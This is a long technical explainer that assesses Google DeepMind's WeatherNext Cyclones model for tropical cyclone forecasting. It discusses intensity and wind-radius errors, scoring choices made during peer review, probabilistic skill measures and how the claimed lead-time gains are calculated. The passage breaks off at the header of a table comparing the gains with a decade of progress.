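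The regional models were a harder test. Over the same three seasons, HWRF and HMON were the best individual models for forecasting intensity in the Atlantic at most lead times, while the two versions of HAFS were mostly better in the East Pacific.

Google DeepMind reports that the model's three-day intensity error was around 11 knots for 2023 to 2025, lower than HWRF's. Hurricane categories 1 to 4 are each about 13 to 24 knots wide, so an error that size is often enough to put a storm in the wrong category.

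The 11-knot error also depends on which storms occurred. In the Atlantic in 2025, the NHC's own intensity errors were 40–50% above their five-year average at lead times from 60 to 120 hours. In the East Pacific, they were 20–30% below average from 48 to 120 hours. The forecasters and their methods were largely the same in both basins, but the Atlantic storms were much harder to predict. Comparing 11 knots with another model's error from a different season or ocean would therefore mean little, a problem the matched comparisons avoid.

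WeatherNext's intensity errors tended to be larger for stronger storms. In reply to a referee, the authors reported correlations of about 0.38 to 0.50 between the error and the storm's actual strength, depending on the lead time (*Peer Review File*). They found no significant correlation between storm strength and the model's advantage over HAFS at one, three or five days, and concluded that the advantage was uniform across weak and strong storms.

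This is encouraging, since a model could get a good average by doing well on the many weak storms and failing on major hurricanes. But the test supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. A correlation near zero rules out a strong straight-line trend, but the lead could still be larger or smaller for storms of middling strength. If the lead stays the same in knots while errors grow with storm strength, it becomes a smaller percentage of the error in the strongest storms. HAFS also had the lower intensity error at a fair number of individual places.

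All these results use the ensemble mean, although according to the supplement, the median (the value with half the members above it and half below) gives the lowest expected absolute error. A few members with a very strong hurricane can raise the mean well above what most of the ensemble predicts. If five members forecast 70, 75, 80, 85 and 140 knots, the mean is 90 and the median is 80. The authors used the mean because forecasters do, even though the median should give their model a lower error.

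A more serious gap is that the supplement's comparisons with physics-based models give the size of the intensity errors but not their bias. A forecaster would treat two models with errors of 11 knots differently if one was usually too low and the other was equally likely to be too high or too low.

### Why global models make storms too weak

A coarse grid averages out a hurricane's strongest winds because they usually blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and each grid cell holds only one wind value. Suppose a cell 28 km wide contains a band 10 km wide with winds of 120 knots, and winds of 80 knots elsewhere. The average across the cell is about 94 knots, so even if the model forecast that average perfectly, a tracking program would report about 94 knots instead of 120.

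Most AI weather models learn from analyses, which are weather maps too coarse to show a hurricane's peak winds. Even a model that reproduced these maps exactly would therefore produce winds that are too weak, and more training on the same maps can't fix this.

Training can also make a model underestimate a storm's wind. Many AI models are trained to produce a single forecast with the smallest possible average error. When the storm's position or strength is uncertain, that forecast is a blurred one between the possibilities, with a lower peak wind. Maier-Gerber and colleagues attribute the low wind forecasts of ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, to both its coarse grid and this kind of training. Its forecasts for storms in 2025 were almost 29 knots too low on average.

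GenCast produces many separate forecasts instead of one compromise, so blurring affects it less. The authors attributed its low winds to the coarse analyses. WeatherNext avoids that limit by learning the recorded maximum wind directly, as well as the winds on the map.

### The corrected version of GenCast

Air accelerates towards low pressure, so storms with lower central pressure generally have stronger winds. This relationship allowed Alet and colleagues to derive GenCast's winds from central pressure. Pressure also varies more smoothly across a storm than wind does, so a coarse map can represent it better.

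They started from a formula that Atkinson and Holliday published in 1977 for storms in the western North Pacific:

maximum wind = 6.7 × (1010 − central pressure)^0.644

The formula uses knots for wind and hectopascals (hPa) for pressure, and takes 1010 hPa as the normal pressure around the storm. A central pressure of 980 hPa gives about 60 knots, and 950 hPa gives about 94. The researchers then adjusted the formula's constants to produce more accurate winds. The adjusted formula can assign a stronger wind to the same pressure, so it can also compensate for a model whose storms have central pressures that are too high. The correction reduced both GenCast's bias and its error, but WeatherNext still had a lower intensity error.

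A referee objected that the formula was dated and suggested a relation that Chavas, Reed and Knaff published in 2017. The older formula gives the same wind for every storm with a given central pressure. But large storms tend to have weaker peak winds than compact ones with the same pressure, and latitude also affects the wind. Newer relations account for both size and latitude.

The authors replied that they did not have time to apply a new formula, because they would have had to fit its constants and redo some maps produced in real time. They added that they did not expect a better formula to make GenCast or ENS more accurate than HAFS on intensity, and that they had introduced the correction only to strengthen a competing model.

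The reply is reasonable for the main claim. The formula has no effect on HAFS, so a better formula would not change WeatherNext's lead over the best physics-based intensity models. But the objection has more force against the authors' description of the corrected GenCast as the strongest possible AI baseline for intensity.

The ECMWF researchers have since achieved more with a correction system called AIFS-TC. It leaves the AIFS weather model unchanged and adds a second system trained to predict the model's intensity errors. One part of this second system uses decision trees, which split cases by features such as the predicted track and strength. The other is a neural network that uses maps of wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained the system on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025.

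The correction cut the average bias from almost −29 knots to about −2 and reduced the intensity error to roughly a third, around 11 knots worldwide. That error was statistically indistinguishable from that of FNV3, Google's live cyclone model. ECMWF published these results three days before the *Nature* paper appeared, so the study could hardly have included AIFS-TC. The results still mean that WeatherNext's lead over GenCast reflects the limits of one simple correction, and that a corrected AI weather model can apparently match Google's in average intensity error.

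### Measuring wind size

A storm has twelve wind radii, one for each of three wind speeds (34, 50 and 64 knots) in each of four quarters. Each radius is the greatest distance from the storm's centre that winds of that strength reach within the quarter. If a narrow band of 34-knot winds extends 250 km to the north-east while most such winds in that quarter stop at 180 km, the radius is 250 km. As with intensity, the study averaged the absolute differences between the forecasts and the best track, measuring those for the radii in kilometres.

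WeatherNext's advantage was more consistent for wind size than for intensity. In the supplement's comparisons for 2023 and 2024, it had smaller size errors than ENS, HRES and GEFS at all three thresholds. It also had smaller errors than all four regional models at every lead time up to five days.

The two versions of HAFS had similar errors and were better than HMON throughout. The three global models also had similar errors. GEFS did slightly better than the other two on 50-knot winds despite its much coarser grid, so a finer grid evidently didn't guarantee a better forecast of storm size, at least among these models.

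The observations behind these scores are weaker than those for track. Cangialosi and colleagues caution that wind radii are more uncertain in the best track, and that data across much of the Atlantic are often insufficient to check them fully. The NHC has reviewed radii after each season only since 2004. Its annual report shows trends for the 34- and 50-knot radii but leaves out the 64-knot radii because some years have too few cases.

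Random mistakes in the storm records add to every model's error and make real differences harder to detect. Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem because they could favor WeatherNext, which trained on radii from the same archive used to score it. If forecasters regularly overestimated the radii of a certain kind of storm, WeatherNext could learn to overestimate them too and would score well for doing so. HAFS calculates its winds from physical equations and would get no such benefit. It is unclear how much of WeatherNext's lead this explains, if any. The concern is smaller for track because a storm's position is easier to observe.

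### Missing radii

Many wind radii in the archive are blank. Some forecasters leave a radius blank when the storm has no winds of that strength, but in other cases nobody recorded the value. The storm's maximum wind is usually enough to tell which is the case. If the maximum is 45 knots, the 50- and 64-knot radii must be zero, but a blank 34-knot radius is missing data because the storm has winds above 34 knots.

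In their first draft, the researchers skipped all missing wind radii. After a referee noticed that there were fewer cases for wind radii than for track or intensity, they filled in zeros where the maximum wind implied them, as they had already done when training the model. About 1–2% of the radii were still missing, and they left those out of the matched tests.

This left two reasonable ways to score a forecast. Unconditional scoring includes every storm and counts absent winds as a radius of zero. Conditional scoring includes a case only if the observed wind and every model's forecast wind exceed the threshold. An invented example with 64-knot radii shows the difference:

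| Storm | Observed wind and radius | Forecast wind and radius | Unconditional error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 knots, 0 km | 45 knots, 0 km | 0 km | Not scored |
| B | 80 knots, 50 km | 75 knots, 40 km | 10 km | 10 km |
| C | 60 knots, 0 km | 70 knots, 30 km | 30 km | Not scored |
| Average | | | 13 km | 10 km |

Storm A is an easy success that lowers the unconditional average error. The error for Storm C is one of intensity, because the forecast wrongly predicted that a tropical storm would be a hurricane and so gave it hurricane-force winds. Conditional scoring excludes both storms and measures only how well a model predicts the size of a wind field that exists.

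The choice of scoring method matters even more for an ensemble. Suppose 20 of 50 members predict a hurricane, with an average 64-knot wind radius of 40 km, and the other 30 predict a weaker storm with no 64-knot winds. Unconditional scoring averages all 50 members, counting the weaker storms as zero, and gives 16 km, while conditional scoring averages only the 20 hurricane members and gives 40 km. If the real storm becomes a hurricane with a radius of 45 km, the error is 29 km with unconditional scoring and 5 km with conditional scoring.

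Neither method is wrong. A town needs to know whether hurricane-force winds will reach it, and for that purpose an unnecessary hurricane forecast should count as an error. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands storm size has good reason to separate it from intensity. Conditional scoring is also what the NHC does, but it leaves far fewer cases. These are the counts for the matched comparison of WeatherNext, ENS and HAFS:

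| Lead time | Unconditional, any threshold | Conditional, 34 knots | Conditional, 50 knots | Conditional, 64 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 743 | 695 | 410 | 247 |
| Day 3 | 406 | 386 | 238 | 127 |
| Day 5 | 226 | 201 | 110 | 65 |

Only a third of the day-one cases qualify for the conditional 64-knot test. If the forecasts correctly gave zero in all the others, including those cases would cut the average error to a third of its conditional value. An average 64-knot error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the zeros were handled. The supplement's comparisons with the global and regional models list as many cases for each of the three thresholds as for track, which indicates that they used unconditional scoring.

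The strike-probability tests needed a different solution, because they score places on a map instead of storms. Where the wind radius for a quarter of a storm was missing, the study excluded the part of that quarter that the winds might have reached, so that forecasts nobody could check would not affect a model's score. The limit was 1,500 km for 34-knot winds, 750 km for 50 knots and 600 km for 64 knots, slightly more than the largest radii since 1980. Places still counted if known winds from another quarter had certainly reached them.

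### The change from 64 to 34 knots

The first draft used 64-knot radii as its main measure of wind size. After the first round of review, the authors switched to 34 knots. They explained that more storms have winds of that strength, and that agencies sometimes report a 34-knot radius but not a 64-knot one. For five-day forecasts, the change raises the number of cases under conditional scoring from 65 to 201.

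The NHC issues watches about 48 hours before it expects storm surge or tropical-storm-force (34-knot) winds, and warnings about 36 hours before, so an error in the 34-knot radius can make a warning come too early or too late. But a model could predict this radius well and still misplace the edge of the more destructive hurricane-force (64-knot) winds.

Changing a main measure during review can raise suspicion, because researchers who have seen several sets of results may choose the most favourable. The authors told the referees that they chose both conditional scoring and 34 knots before seeing the new results. Nobody outside the team can confirm this, and the team had already seen the 64-knot results, which were in their first draft.

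The researchers showed the referees all six combinations of threshold and scoring method and offered to use a different one if the referees preferred it, which is a better safeguard. WeatherNext did better than its rivals in the unmatched tests and "in all except one day" of the matched ones. Because its lead was so consistent, the switch could have changed the size of the lead but not the overall result.

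The accuracy of the radius forecasts also depends on how the software extracts the radii from the network's output. The model's live radius forecasts improved greatly after a software change in September 2025, although the network stayed the same.

### The radius of maximum wind

WeatherNext also predicts the radius of maximum wind, the distance from the storm's centre to its strongest winds. Two hurricanes can have the same 34-knot radii while the strongest winds are 20 km from the centre in one and 60 km in the other. This distance affects storm surge and the area that the most extreme winds cross at landfall. A referee therefore asked for results on the radius of maximum wind, or an explanation of why they were not included.

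They left it out because the archive has far fewer values for it than for the other wind radii, they doubted the accuracy of those values, and the interpolated version of HAFS that the NHC distributes does not include it.

The researchers ran a check for the referee using storms from 2023 and 2024. Because the official interpolated forecast was unusable for this, they interpolated the original HAFS output themselves, in the same way as WeatherNext's. WeatherNext had smaller errors than both HAFS and ENS at every lead time. The researchers left the comparison out of the paper because they did not trust the data enough. In the supplement, they mention only that internal tests showed significant improvements.

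The researchers were justified in leaving out a result that favoured their own model, and their caution is reassuring. The referee had pointed out that the NHC began reviewing this measure after each season only in 2021, and only in the Atlantic. Most of the training data is older, so the network probably learned partly from poor estimates. The referee considered the Atlantic records for 2023 and 2024 more reliable and suggested using those. The researchers' check also included the East Pacific, as their main comparison did, so a test on Atlantic storms alone would have been stronger evidence.

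## Probability forecasts and rapid intensification

An ensemble mean gives a forecaster one position and one wind speed, but not the chance of a much worse outcome. Suppose 40 of 50 members forecast a peak wind of 60 knots and the other ten forecast 120. The mean is 72 knots, a weak hurricane. Four times out of five, the mean would be 12 knots too high, which is close to WeatherNext's average error at three days. But a town that prepared for 72 knots would be unprepared for the one-in-five chance of a category 4 hurricane.

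To test the probability forecasts, Alet and colleagues treated the share of ensemble members that predicted an outcome as its probability. They used several scores because a set of probabilities can be wrong in more than one way.

### Scoring the whole ensemble

For intensity and wind radii they used the CRPS, the same score as in the general weather test:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, such as a storm's maximum wind, and X and X′ are the forecasts of two members picked independently at random. The vertical bars denote absolute value, and E is the average over all possible picks. The score has the same units as the forecast, and lower is better.

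In this invented example, Ensemble A forecasts 75, 80 and 85 knots, and Ensemble B forecasts 50, 80 and 110 knots. Both have a mean of 80 knots.

| Observed wind | Ensemble | Error of the mean | Average distance from observed wind | Half the average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | A | 30 | 30.0 | 2.2 | 27.8 |
| 110 | B | 30 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 80 | A | 0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
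| 80 | B | 0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

If the storm reaches 110 knots, both means are 30 knots off, but B gets the better CRPS because its wide spread allowed for that outcome. A does better if the storm stays at 80, because B's spread was wider than it needed to be. Over many storms, a model scores best on average when its probabilities match how often events happen. If all the members agree, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

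Two random picks from an ensemble can be the same member, which adds a distance of zero and makes the spread look too small, especially in small ensembles. The study therefore used a "fair" version of the score that averages only over pairs of different members. This cuts B's score for the 110-knot storm from 16.7 to 10. With 50 members, the correction raises the second term by only about 2%, but it grows when many members lose the storm.

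The energy score does the same job for positions. It replaces the difference between two numbers with the distance between two points:

Energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

In the earlier example of three members each 100 km from the storm in different directions, the average distance between two random picks is 113 km. The energy score, without the small-ensemble correction, is 100 − 57 = 43 km. If a shared error shifts all three members 150 km north, their spread stays the same but the score rises to 123 km. As with track error, the study calculated the energy score only where at least 30% of members still had the storm, so the score doesn't measure how well a model predicts whether a storm will survive.

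### Spread and reliability

A simpler check divides an ensemble's spread by the error of its mean. The spread is the typical distance of the members from their mean, and the error is the typical distance of that mean from the observed storm. Both are root-mean-square averages, which give large distances extra weight. A ratio of 1 means the ensemble was about as uncertain as it should have been. If the spread is 70 km and the error is 100 km, the ratio is 0.7 and the ensemble is overconfident.

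The ratio can hide errors that offset each other. Suppose the ensemble mean is 50 km off for one storm and 150 km off for another, while the spread is 150 km for the first and 50 km for the second. The ratio across both storms is 1, even though the spread was larger for the storm with the smaller error. The energy score is less prone to this problem because it compares error and spread for each forecast separately. Alet and colleagues gave this as their reason for keeping both measures when a referee complained of repetition in the track results.

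To make a reliability diagram, the researchers grouped forecasts into bands 10 percentage points wide and compared the average forecast probability in each band with how often the event happened. If 200 forecasts in the 20–30% band average 24% and are reliable, the event should happen about 48 times. A reliable forecast isn't necessarily useful. A model that always gave the long-term average chance of a hurricane would be reliable, but its forecast would be the same in a dangerous week as in a quiet one.

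### Results against ENS and GenCast

In the supplement, Alet and colleagues report that WeatherNext improved on ENS in the energy score for position and in the CRPS for maximum wind and all three wind radii. It also improved on GenCast for position and maximum wind. They mark the lead times at which each improvement was statistically significant but do not quantify the gains there. Even the smaller version, WeatherNext Cyclones Mini, mostly did better than earlier models on the probability measures, although it did worse than the full version.

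The gain over ENS in intensity is the least surprising of these gains, because global models make storms too weak and even a wide ensemble spread only partly makes up for that. The corrected version of GenCast was a stronger baseline. The study left HAFS, which produces a single forecast, out of these comparisons, so they don't show how WeatherNext's intensity probabilities would compare with those from an ensemble of high-resolution regional forecasts.

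For track, much of the improvement probably came from smaller errors rather than a better-judged spread. The first draft said the model's calibration (how well its spread matched its errors) was similar to that of ENS, then implied it was better. The authors reworded the passage after a referee pointed out the contradiction. However, the supplement reports that WeatherNext's track probabilities were clearly more reliable than those of ENS and GenCast, and that its wind probabilities were clearly more reliable than those of ENS.

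Outside tests gave more mixed results. Chalumeau and colleagues checked the spread of FGN, the version of the model without storm records, by ranking the analysed wind at each point among the winds from 49 members. If an ensemble of that size is well calibrated, the analysed wind should be stronger than every member about 2% of the time and weaker than every member equally often. For the 2025 storms, the analysed wind fell outside FGN's range too often, especially above it. FGN's winds therefore had too little spread and were somewhat too weak, while ENS's winds had too much spread at short and intermediate lead times.

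That result concerns the winds on FGN's weather maps. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts a storm's maximum wind and wind radii separately from those maps, so it may not have the same fault. But anyone who calculates the chance of damaging winds from the maps alone would probably underestimate it.

AI ensembles do not always give better probability forecasts than physics-based ones. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, a separate benchmark in which the American physics-based ensemble GEFS had a better CRPS for track than the AI ensembles tested. They caution that its models, seasons and scoring methods differ too much from theirs for a direct comparison.

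### Strike probabilities

People deciding whether to evacuate or close a port need to know how likely a storm is to hit a particular place. In their earlier paper on FGN, Alet and colleagues divided the map into one-degree cells and calculated each cell's track probability as the share of ensemble members with a storm centre in it. If 10 of 50 members have a storm centre in a cell, its probability is 20%. The cyclone study also calculated the chance of winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 knots.

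An instantaneous probability is the chance of a strike at a given moment, while a cumulative probability is the chance of at least one strike up to that moment. To calculate the cumulative version, the researchers had to fill in the storm's path between six-hourly positions. A storm moving at 20 km/h covers 120 km in six hours. If its hurricane-force winds reach 40 km from the centre, the areas they cover at the two times are 40 km apart, and a town in the gap would wrongly appear safe if the path were not filled in.

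The study used relative economic value to measure how useful these probabilities are. Suppose a boatyard can pay $5,000 (the cost, C) to secure its boats before a storm, and would lose $100,000 (the loss, L) if the storm hit them unsecured. If the probability of a hit is p, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L. Securing the boats is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/L. Here C/L is 0.05, so the yard should secure its boats whenever the probability of a hit is above 5%.

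Suppose the yard makes this decision 1,000 times and a storm hits ten times. Using an imperfect forecast, the yard protects its boats 50 times, including before eight of the ten storms.

| Policy | Times protected | Unprotected hits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000,000 |
| Never protect | 0 | 10 | $1,000,000 |
| Follow the forecast | 50 | 2 | $450,000 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 10 | 0 | $50,000 |

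Without a forecast, the cheapest policy is never to protect. Compared with that policy, the imperfect forecast saves $550,000 and a perfect one would save $950,000, so the imperfect forecast's relative economic value is 550,000 / 950,000, or about 0.58. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than knowing the long-term frequency scores 0. The score depends on C/L, the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents, so researchers plot it for users whose protection costs anywhere from very little to almost as much as the damage.

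For each user, the study tried every probability threshold, not just C/L, and reported the highest value, so a model whose probabilities are consistently too low can still score well. The yard might do best by acting at 3%, for example, but it would have to know that in advance. The separate reliability result matters because users of a reliable forecast can simply act at their own C/L.

Alet and colleagues calculated the value of track and wind probabilities at three, five, seven and ten days. They report that WeatherNext provided substantial value compared with ENS "on many lead times", and that its cumulative probabilities were significantly more valuable than those of ENS and GenCast. GenCast was included only in the track test. The claim about "many" lead times is weaker than the one for average track error, which covered every lead time up to five days. In the supplement, they plot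 the results as curves and test significance separately across the range of cost-loss ratios, so there is no single figure for the gain at any of the four lead times.

Two earlier comparisons support the result for track. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced the older model, reported significantly higher value than ENS across a broad range of cost-loss ratios at one day. At longer lead times, up to seven days, the advantage was limited to smaller ratios. That test scored each model against storms found in its own kind of analysis, and the gap narrowed when both were scored against the analysis used for ENS. Alet and colleagues found in 2025 that FGN beat GenCast at lead times up to five days for almost every ratio at which either model was useful, with the largest gains at small ratios and longer lead times. Small ratios matter most for cyclones because preparing usually costs far less than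 being hit unprepared.

Chalumeau and colleagues found a similar ranking when they compared where the models placed the strongest winds, after removing any overall bias in strength. FGN did best at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast and then ENS. FGN's probabilities could therefore help people decide where to prepare, even though its winds were too weak.

### What 1,000 members add

A 50-member ensemble can give probabilities only in steps of 2%. This is too coarse for a hospital or chemical plant that should act on a risk of one in a thousand. If an outcome has a true probability of 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 independent members will show it. With 1,000 members, the chance that none will show it is less than one in 10,000.

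If an ensemble's spread is about right, going from 50 to 1,000 members reduces the typical error of its mean forecast by only about 1%. The extra members are mainly useful for estimating the probability of rare outcomes. But if the model gives a dangerous track a probability of 0.1% when the real chance is 5%, adding members makes the 0.1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

The published example is for users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.001, meaning that protection costs a thousandth of the possible loss. For these users, Alet and colleagues report that 1,000 members at seven days had a higher relative economic value than 50 members at five days, a gain of more than two days of warning. This case is too extreme to be much of a guide for the boatyard, which acts at a 5% probability.

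The first draft contained a different comparison. A referee who suggested clearer wording for it referred to a rise from 0.5 with 50 members to 0.7 with 1,000. These were probably relative economic values, because the authors replaced the sentence with the one about the 0.001 ratio. But neither the referee nor the authors named the measure in their exchange, and the authors dropped both figures, so the rise is not good evidence of what the larger ensemble adds.

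Google produces the large ensemble by extending the small one. Each of the four networks first makes 16 forecasts, and the 50-member ensemble takes 12 or 13 from each. The networks then make another 240 forecasts each, for a total of 1,024, and the system keeps 1,000. The whole process, including saving the data, takes about 20 minutes on 256 TPU chips. A referee observed that most readers have no access to such equipment, and the researchers added the hardware details to the paper. Forecasters don't need the chips if Google runs the model and shares its output, but an agency would need them to run 1,000 members itself.

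### Rapid intensification

Rapid intensification is a rise in a storm's maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. It can turn a tropical storm into a major hurricane in little more than a day, when people may have prepared for a much weaker storm. An ensemble mean predicts it poorly. If 10 of 50 members show the storm strengthening by 35 knots in 24 hours and the rest show it strengthening by 5, the mean rises by only 11 knots, although the ensemble implies a 20% chance of rapid intensification.

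To turn that percentage into a yes-or-no forecast, a forecaster has to choose the share of members that counts as a "yes". A low threshold catches more events but causes more false alarms. This invented example has 200 forecasts and 20 cases of rapid intensification:

| Share of members required | "Yes" forecasts | Correct | Missed events | False alarms | Detection rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
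| 10% | 50 | 16 | 4 | 34 | 80% | 32% |
| 30% | 20 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 20% | 80% |

The detection rate (recall in machine learning) is the share of real events that the model forecast, and the success rate (precision) is the share of its "yes" forecasts that were right. The critical success index combines the two by dividing the number of correct "yes" forecasts by that number plus misses and false alarms. In the example it is 30%, 38% and 19% for the three thresholds, so the middle threshold scores best. A forecaster might still choose the lowest threshold if missing an event would be far worse than a false alarm.

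A regional model such as HAFS makes one forecast, which either includes rapid intensification or does not. Its detection rate and success rate therefore appear as a single point on a chart, while WeatherNext has a point for each threshold. One referee recommended publication but found it "difficult to see" from this chart how WeatherNext improved on the regional models. The referee guessed that most of WeatherNext's points had a higher critical success index, and asked for fewer points with clearer labels.

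Alet and colleagues kept all the points, saying that they did not want to pick favourable thresholds, and explained them more fully. They also rewrote the claim to say that WeatherNext "often achieves a better precision for the same level of recall" than leading operational models in the Atlantic and East Pacific. This means that it often raised fewer false alarms than those models when it caught the same share of events.

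Comparing models at the same detection rate is fair, because otherwise a model with many thresholds would have many chances to beat a single point. But "often" is a modest claim, and the supplement's significance tests do not include rapid intensification, which is rare enough that a few storms could noticeably change the result. Another referee was more impressed, and considered the improvement significant in a field with no equivalent global product. The evidence suggests a real but modest advantage over the regional models. Forecasters may find it just as valuable to be able to choose a threshold, which a single HAFS run doesn't allow.

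The test also covers only the first 24 hours of each forecast. The first draft implied that rapid intensification could be evaluated only in this period, and the sceptical referee objected that forecasters also evaluate it at longer lead times. The authors changed the wording but kept the limit, which they said follows the NHC's practice. The test therefore does not show whether the model can predict rapid strengthening two or three days ahead, when the NHC is deciding whether to issue a hurricane watch.

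A referee asked whether the model might produce false jumps in storm strength, because it does not use its own previous wind estimate at each six-hour step. Alet and colleagues replied that such jumps would create many false alarms for rapid intensification, and that they had not seen this. They could not rule out small inconsistencies, but said that forecasters using the live model had not reported any jumps.

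The smaller open model, WeatherNext Cyclones Mini, gives less reliable probabilities of rapid intensification than the full version. Alet and colleagues attribute this to too much spread among ensemble members at short lead times, which they link to the model's coarser input data. The extra spread means more members will cross the 30-knot threshold by chance, so the smaller model probably overstates the risk for many storms that strengthen only slowly.

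## How the extra day of lead time is calculated

Lead-time gain is how much further ahead one model can forecast than another with the same average error. If its three-day forecasts are as accurate as the other model's two-day forecasts, the gain is 24 hours. Hours provide a common scale for track, intensity and wind size, which are otherwise measured in kilometres or knots. But the gain also depends on how quickly errors grow with lead time. When they grow slowly, a modest improvement in accuracy can produce a large gain.

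### Turning a smaller error into hours

The calculation starts with the rival's average error at some lead time, T. The next step is to find the later lead time, T′, at which the AI model has the same average error. The gain is the difference between the two:

gain = T′ − T, where the AI model's error at T′ equals the rival's error at T

Here is an example with invented track errors:

| Lead time | Rival's track error | AI model's track error | Lead-time gain |
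|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 60 km | 40 km | 12 hours |
| Day 2 | 110 km | 80 km | 14 hours |
| Day 3 | 180 km | 130 km | 17 hours |
| Day 4 | 280 km | 200 km | 19 hours |
| Day 5 | 400 km | 300 km | Unknown |

At day three, the physics-based model's error is 180 km and the AI model's is 130 km. The AI model's error reaches 200 km at day four. If it grows steadily between those days, it takes about 17 hours to rise from 130 km to 180 km, so the AI model gains about 17 hours of lead time.

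The last row has no answer because the AI model's error is still below 400 km on day five, so any figure would require a guess about day six. Alet and colleagues avoided this problem in their general weather test by calculating gains only up to ten days, although the forecasts run to 15 days.

The second invented example is for intensity. This time the AI model's error is 3 knots smaller at every lead time:

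| Lead time | Rival's intensity error | AI model's intensity error | Lead-time gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 8 knots | 5 knots | 18 hours |
| Day 2 | 12 knots | 9 knots | 24 hours |
| Day 3 | 15 knots | 12 knots | 48 hours |
| Day 4 | 17 knots | 14 knots | Unknown |
| Day 5 | 18 knots | 15 knots | Unknown |

The same 3-knot improvement adds 18 hours of lead time at an error of 8 knots and two days at 15 knots, because errors grow quickly at first and then level off. The gain is roughly the reduction in error divided by the rate at which the AI model's error grows. Between days three and five that rate is 1.5 knots a day, so a 3-knot reduction adds two days. If the errors stopped growing, even a tiny improvement would produce an enormous gain. A gain in hours therefore means little without the error level at which it was measured.

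Lead-time gain can also be skewed because the two errors it compares can come from different sets of storms. It sets the physics-based model's error at day two against the AI model's error at day three, and some storms have ended by then. The gain would be too small if the storms that lasted were harder to forecast than the rest, and too large if they were easier. A matched comparison at day two avoids this problem because both models forecast the same storms.

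### The measured gains

Alet and colleagues give two figures for cyclones, each at a single error level, and two averages for general weather:

| Comparison | Error level | Reduction in error | Lead-time gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track, against ENS | 300 km | 100 km | 27 hours |
| Intensity, against HWRF | 15 knots | 4 knots | 40 hours |
| General weather, against ENS | Average of many | 10.8% | 26.2 hours |
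| General weather, against GenCast | Average of many | 7.3% | 18.8 hours |

The cyclone figures come from the 2023 and 2024 seasons. Dividing each reduction in error by the corresponding gain in lead time gives the approximate rate at which errors were growing, which was about 89 km a day for track and 2.4 knots a day for intensity. At that rate, intensity error takes about ten hours to grow by one knot, so a reduction of only 4 knots, less than a third of the width of most hurricane categories, amounts to a gain of about 40 hours. A change of one knot in either model's average error would therefore change the gain by about ten hours.

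The general weather figures come from 2023. The researchers calculated a separate gain for each variable, height and lead time, using the CRPS to measure error, and then averaged the results. For general weather, a 10.8% reduction in error corresponded to about as many extra hours of lead time as a much larger percentage reduction did for cyclone tracks. This is probably partly because errors in global weather forecasts level off at long lead times, as in the second invented example. The percentage and the hours also cover slightly different ranges, since the percentage includes forecasts out to 15 days.

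The gains over ENS also vary widely around the 26.2-hour average. The colour scale on their chart stops at 72 hours, and some variables high in the atmosphere reach that limit, so a few very large gains may have raised the average. The comparison with GenCast included more heights and one more variable, vertical wind, so the difference between 26.2 and 18.8 hours is only a rough guide to how far GenCast was ahead of ENS.

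The calculated gain in lead time depends on the choice of comparison. In June 2025, when it opened its cyclone forecasts to the public, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its model's five-day track forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of ENS. That made them about as accurate as ENS's three-and-a-half-day forecasts, a gain of 36 hours. This calculation starts with the AI model's lead time and finds the equivalent ENS lead time, rather than the reverse, but it measures the same kind of gap.

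The 36-hour figure and the later 27-hour figure both come from comparing track forecasts with those of ENS for 2023 and 2024. The earlier figure covered only the North Atlantic and East Pacific, and it used a fixed lead time of five days, while the later one used a fixed error of 300 km. The company described the evaluations behind the earlier figure as initial. Each figure could be right for its own set of forecasts, but quoting one without these details could introduce an error of nine hours.

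Google DeepMind summarised the gain in the *Nature* paper as more than 24 hours on average for track, intensity and wind structure. The abstract, which Human Progress reprinted, puts it at "a day or more" over leading operational models. Both summaries are reasonable for track, where the gain was 27 hours over ENS, the strongest competing model.

For intensity, "more than 24 hours" is a safer figure than 40, because the 40 hours apply only to the comparison with HWRF, an older model. The paper's main comparison used HAFS. For wind size, neither the announcement nor the supplement gives an exact number of hours, so neither can confirm the summary's claim. WeatherNext's smaller wind-size errors show that there was some gain in lead time, but not how much.

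### What forecasters would gain in practice

Both cyclone figures come from late forecasts, which are the models' output before it is adjusted to the storm's latest position and strength. The main results use interpolated forecasts instead.

A delay that affects both models equally doesn't change the gain in lead time. Suppose another model reaches a certain error after 72 hours and the AI model reaches it after 96. If both forecasts are six hours old when a forecaster uses them, they reach that error 66 and 90 hours later, so the gap is still 24 hours. The delay is longer for ENS, because forecasters normally have an ENS run that is twelve hours old. If the other model in this example were ENS, its forecast would reach that error after only 60 hours, and the gap would grow to 30 hours.

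By this reasoning, the 27-hour gain over ENS could be as much as 33 hours in practice, but it is probably smaller because interpolation makes up for part of the delay.

Interpolation's effect on the intensity figure is harder to predict. It removes a constant bias, so it would narrow the gap in error if HWRF had more of that bias than WeatherNext, and widen it if WeatherNext had more. Even a one-knot change in the gap would shift the lead time by about ten hours. Calculating the 40 hours from interpolated forecasts would have settled this.

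### Is it a decade of progress?

Alet and colleagues tested the claim of a decade's progress by measuring how much the physics-based models improved between two periods centred ten years apart. Averaging over several seasons reduces the effect of years when storms were unusually easy or difficult to forecast.

For track, they compared the ENS ensemble mean in 2005–2014 with the same model's mean in 2015–2024, using storms worldwide. For intensity, they compared HWRF in 2009–2014 and 2019–2024 in the Atlantic and East Pacific. Dividing WeatherNext's gain by the older model's gain gives its equivalent in years:

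| Measure | Physics-based gain in ten years | WeatherNext's gain | Equivalent progress |
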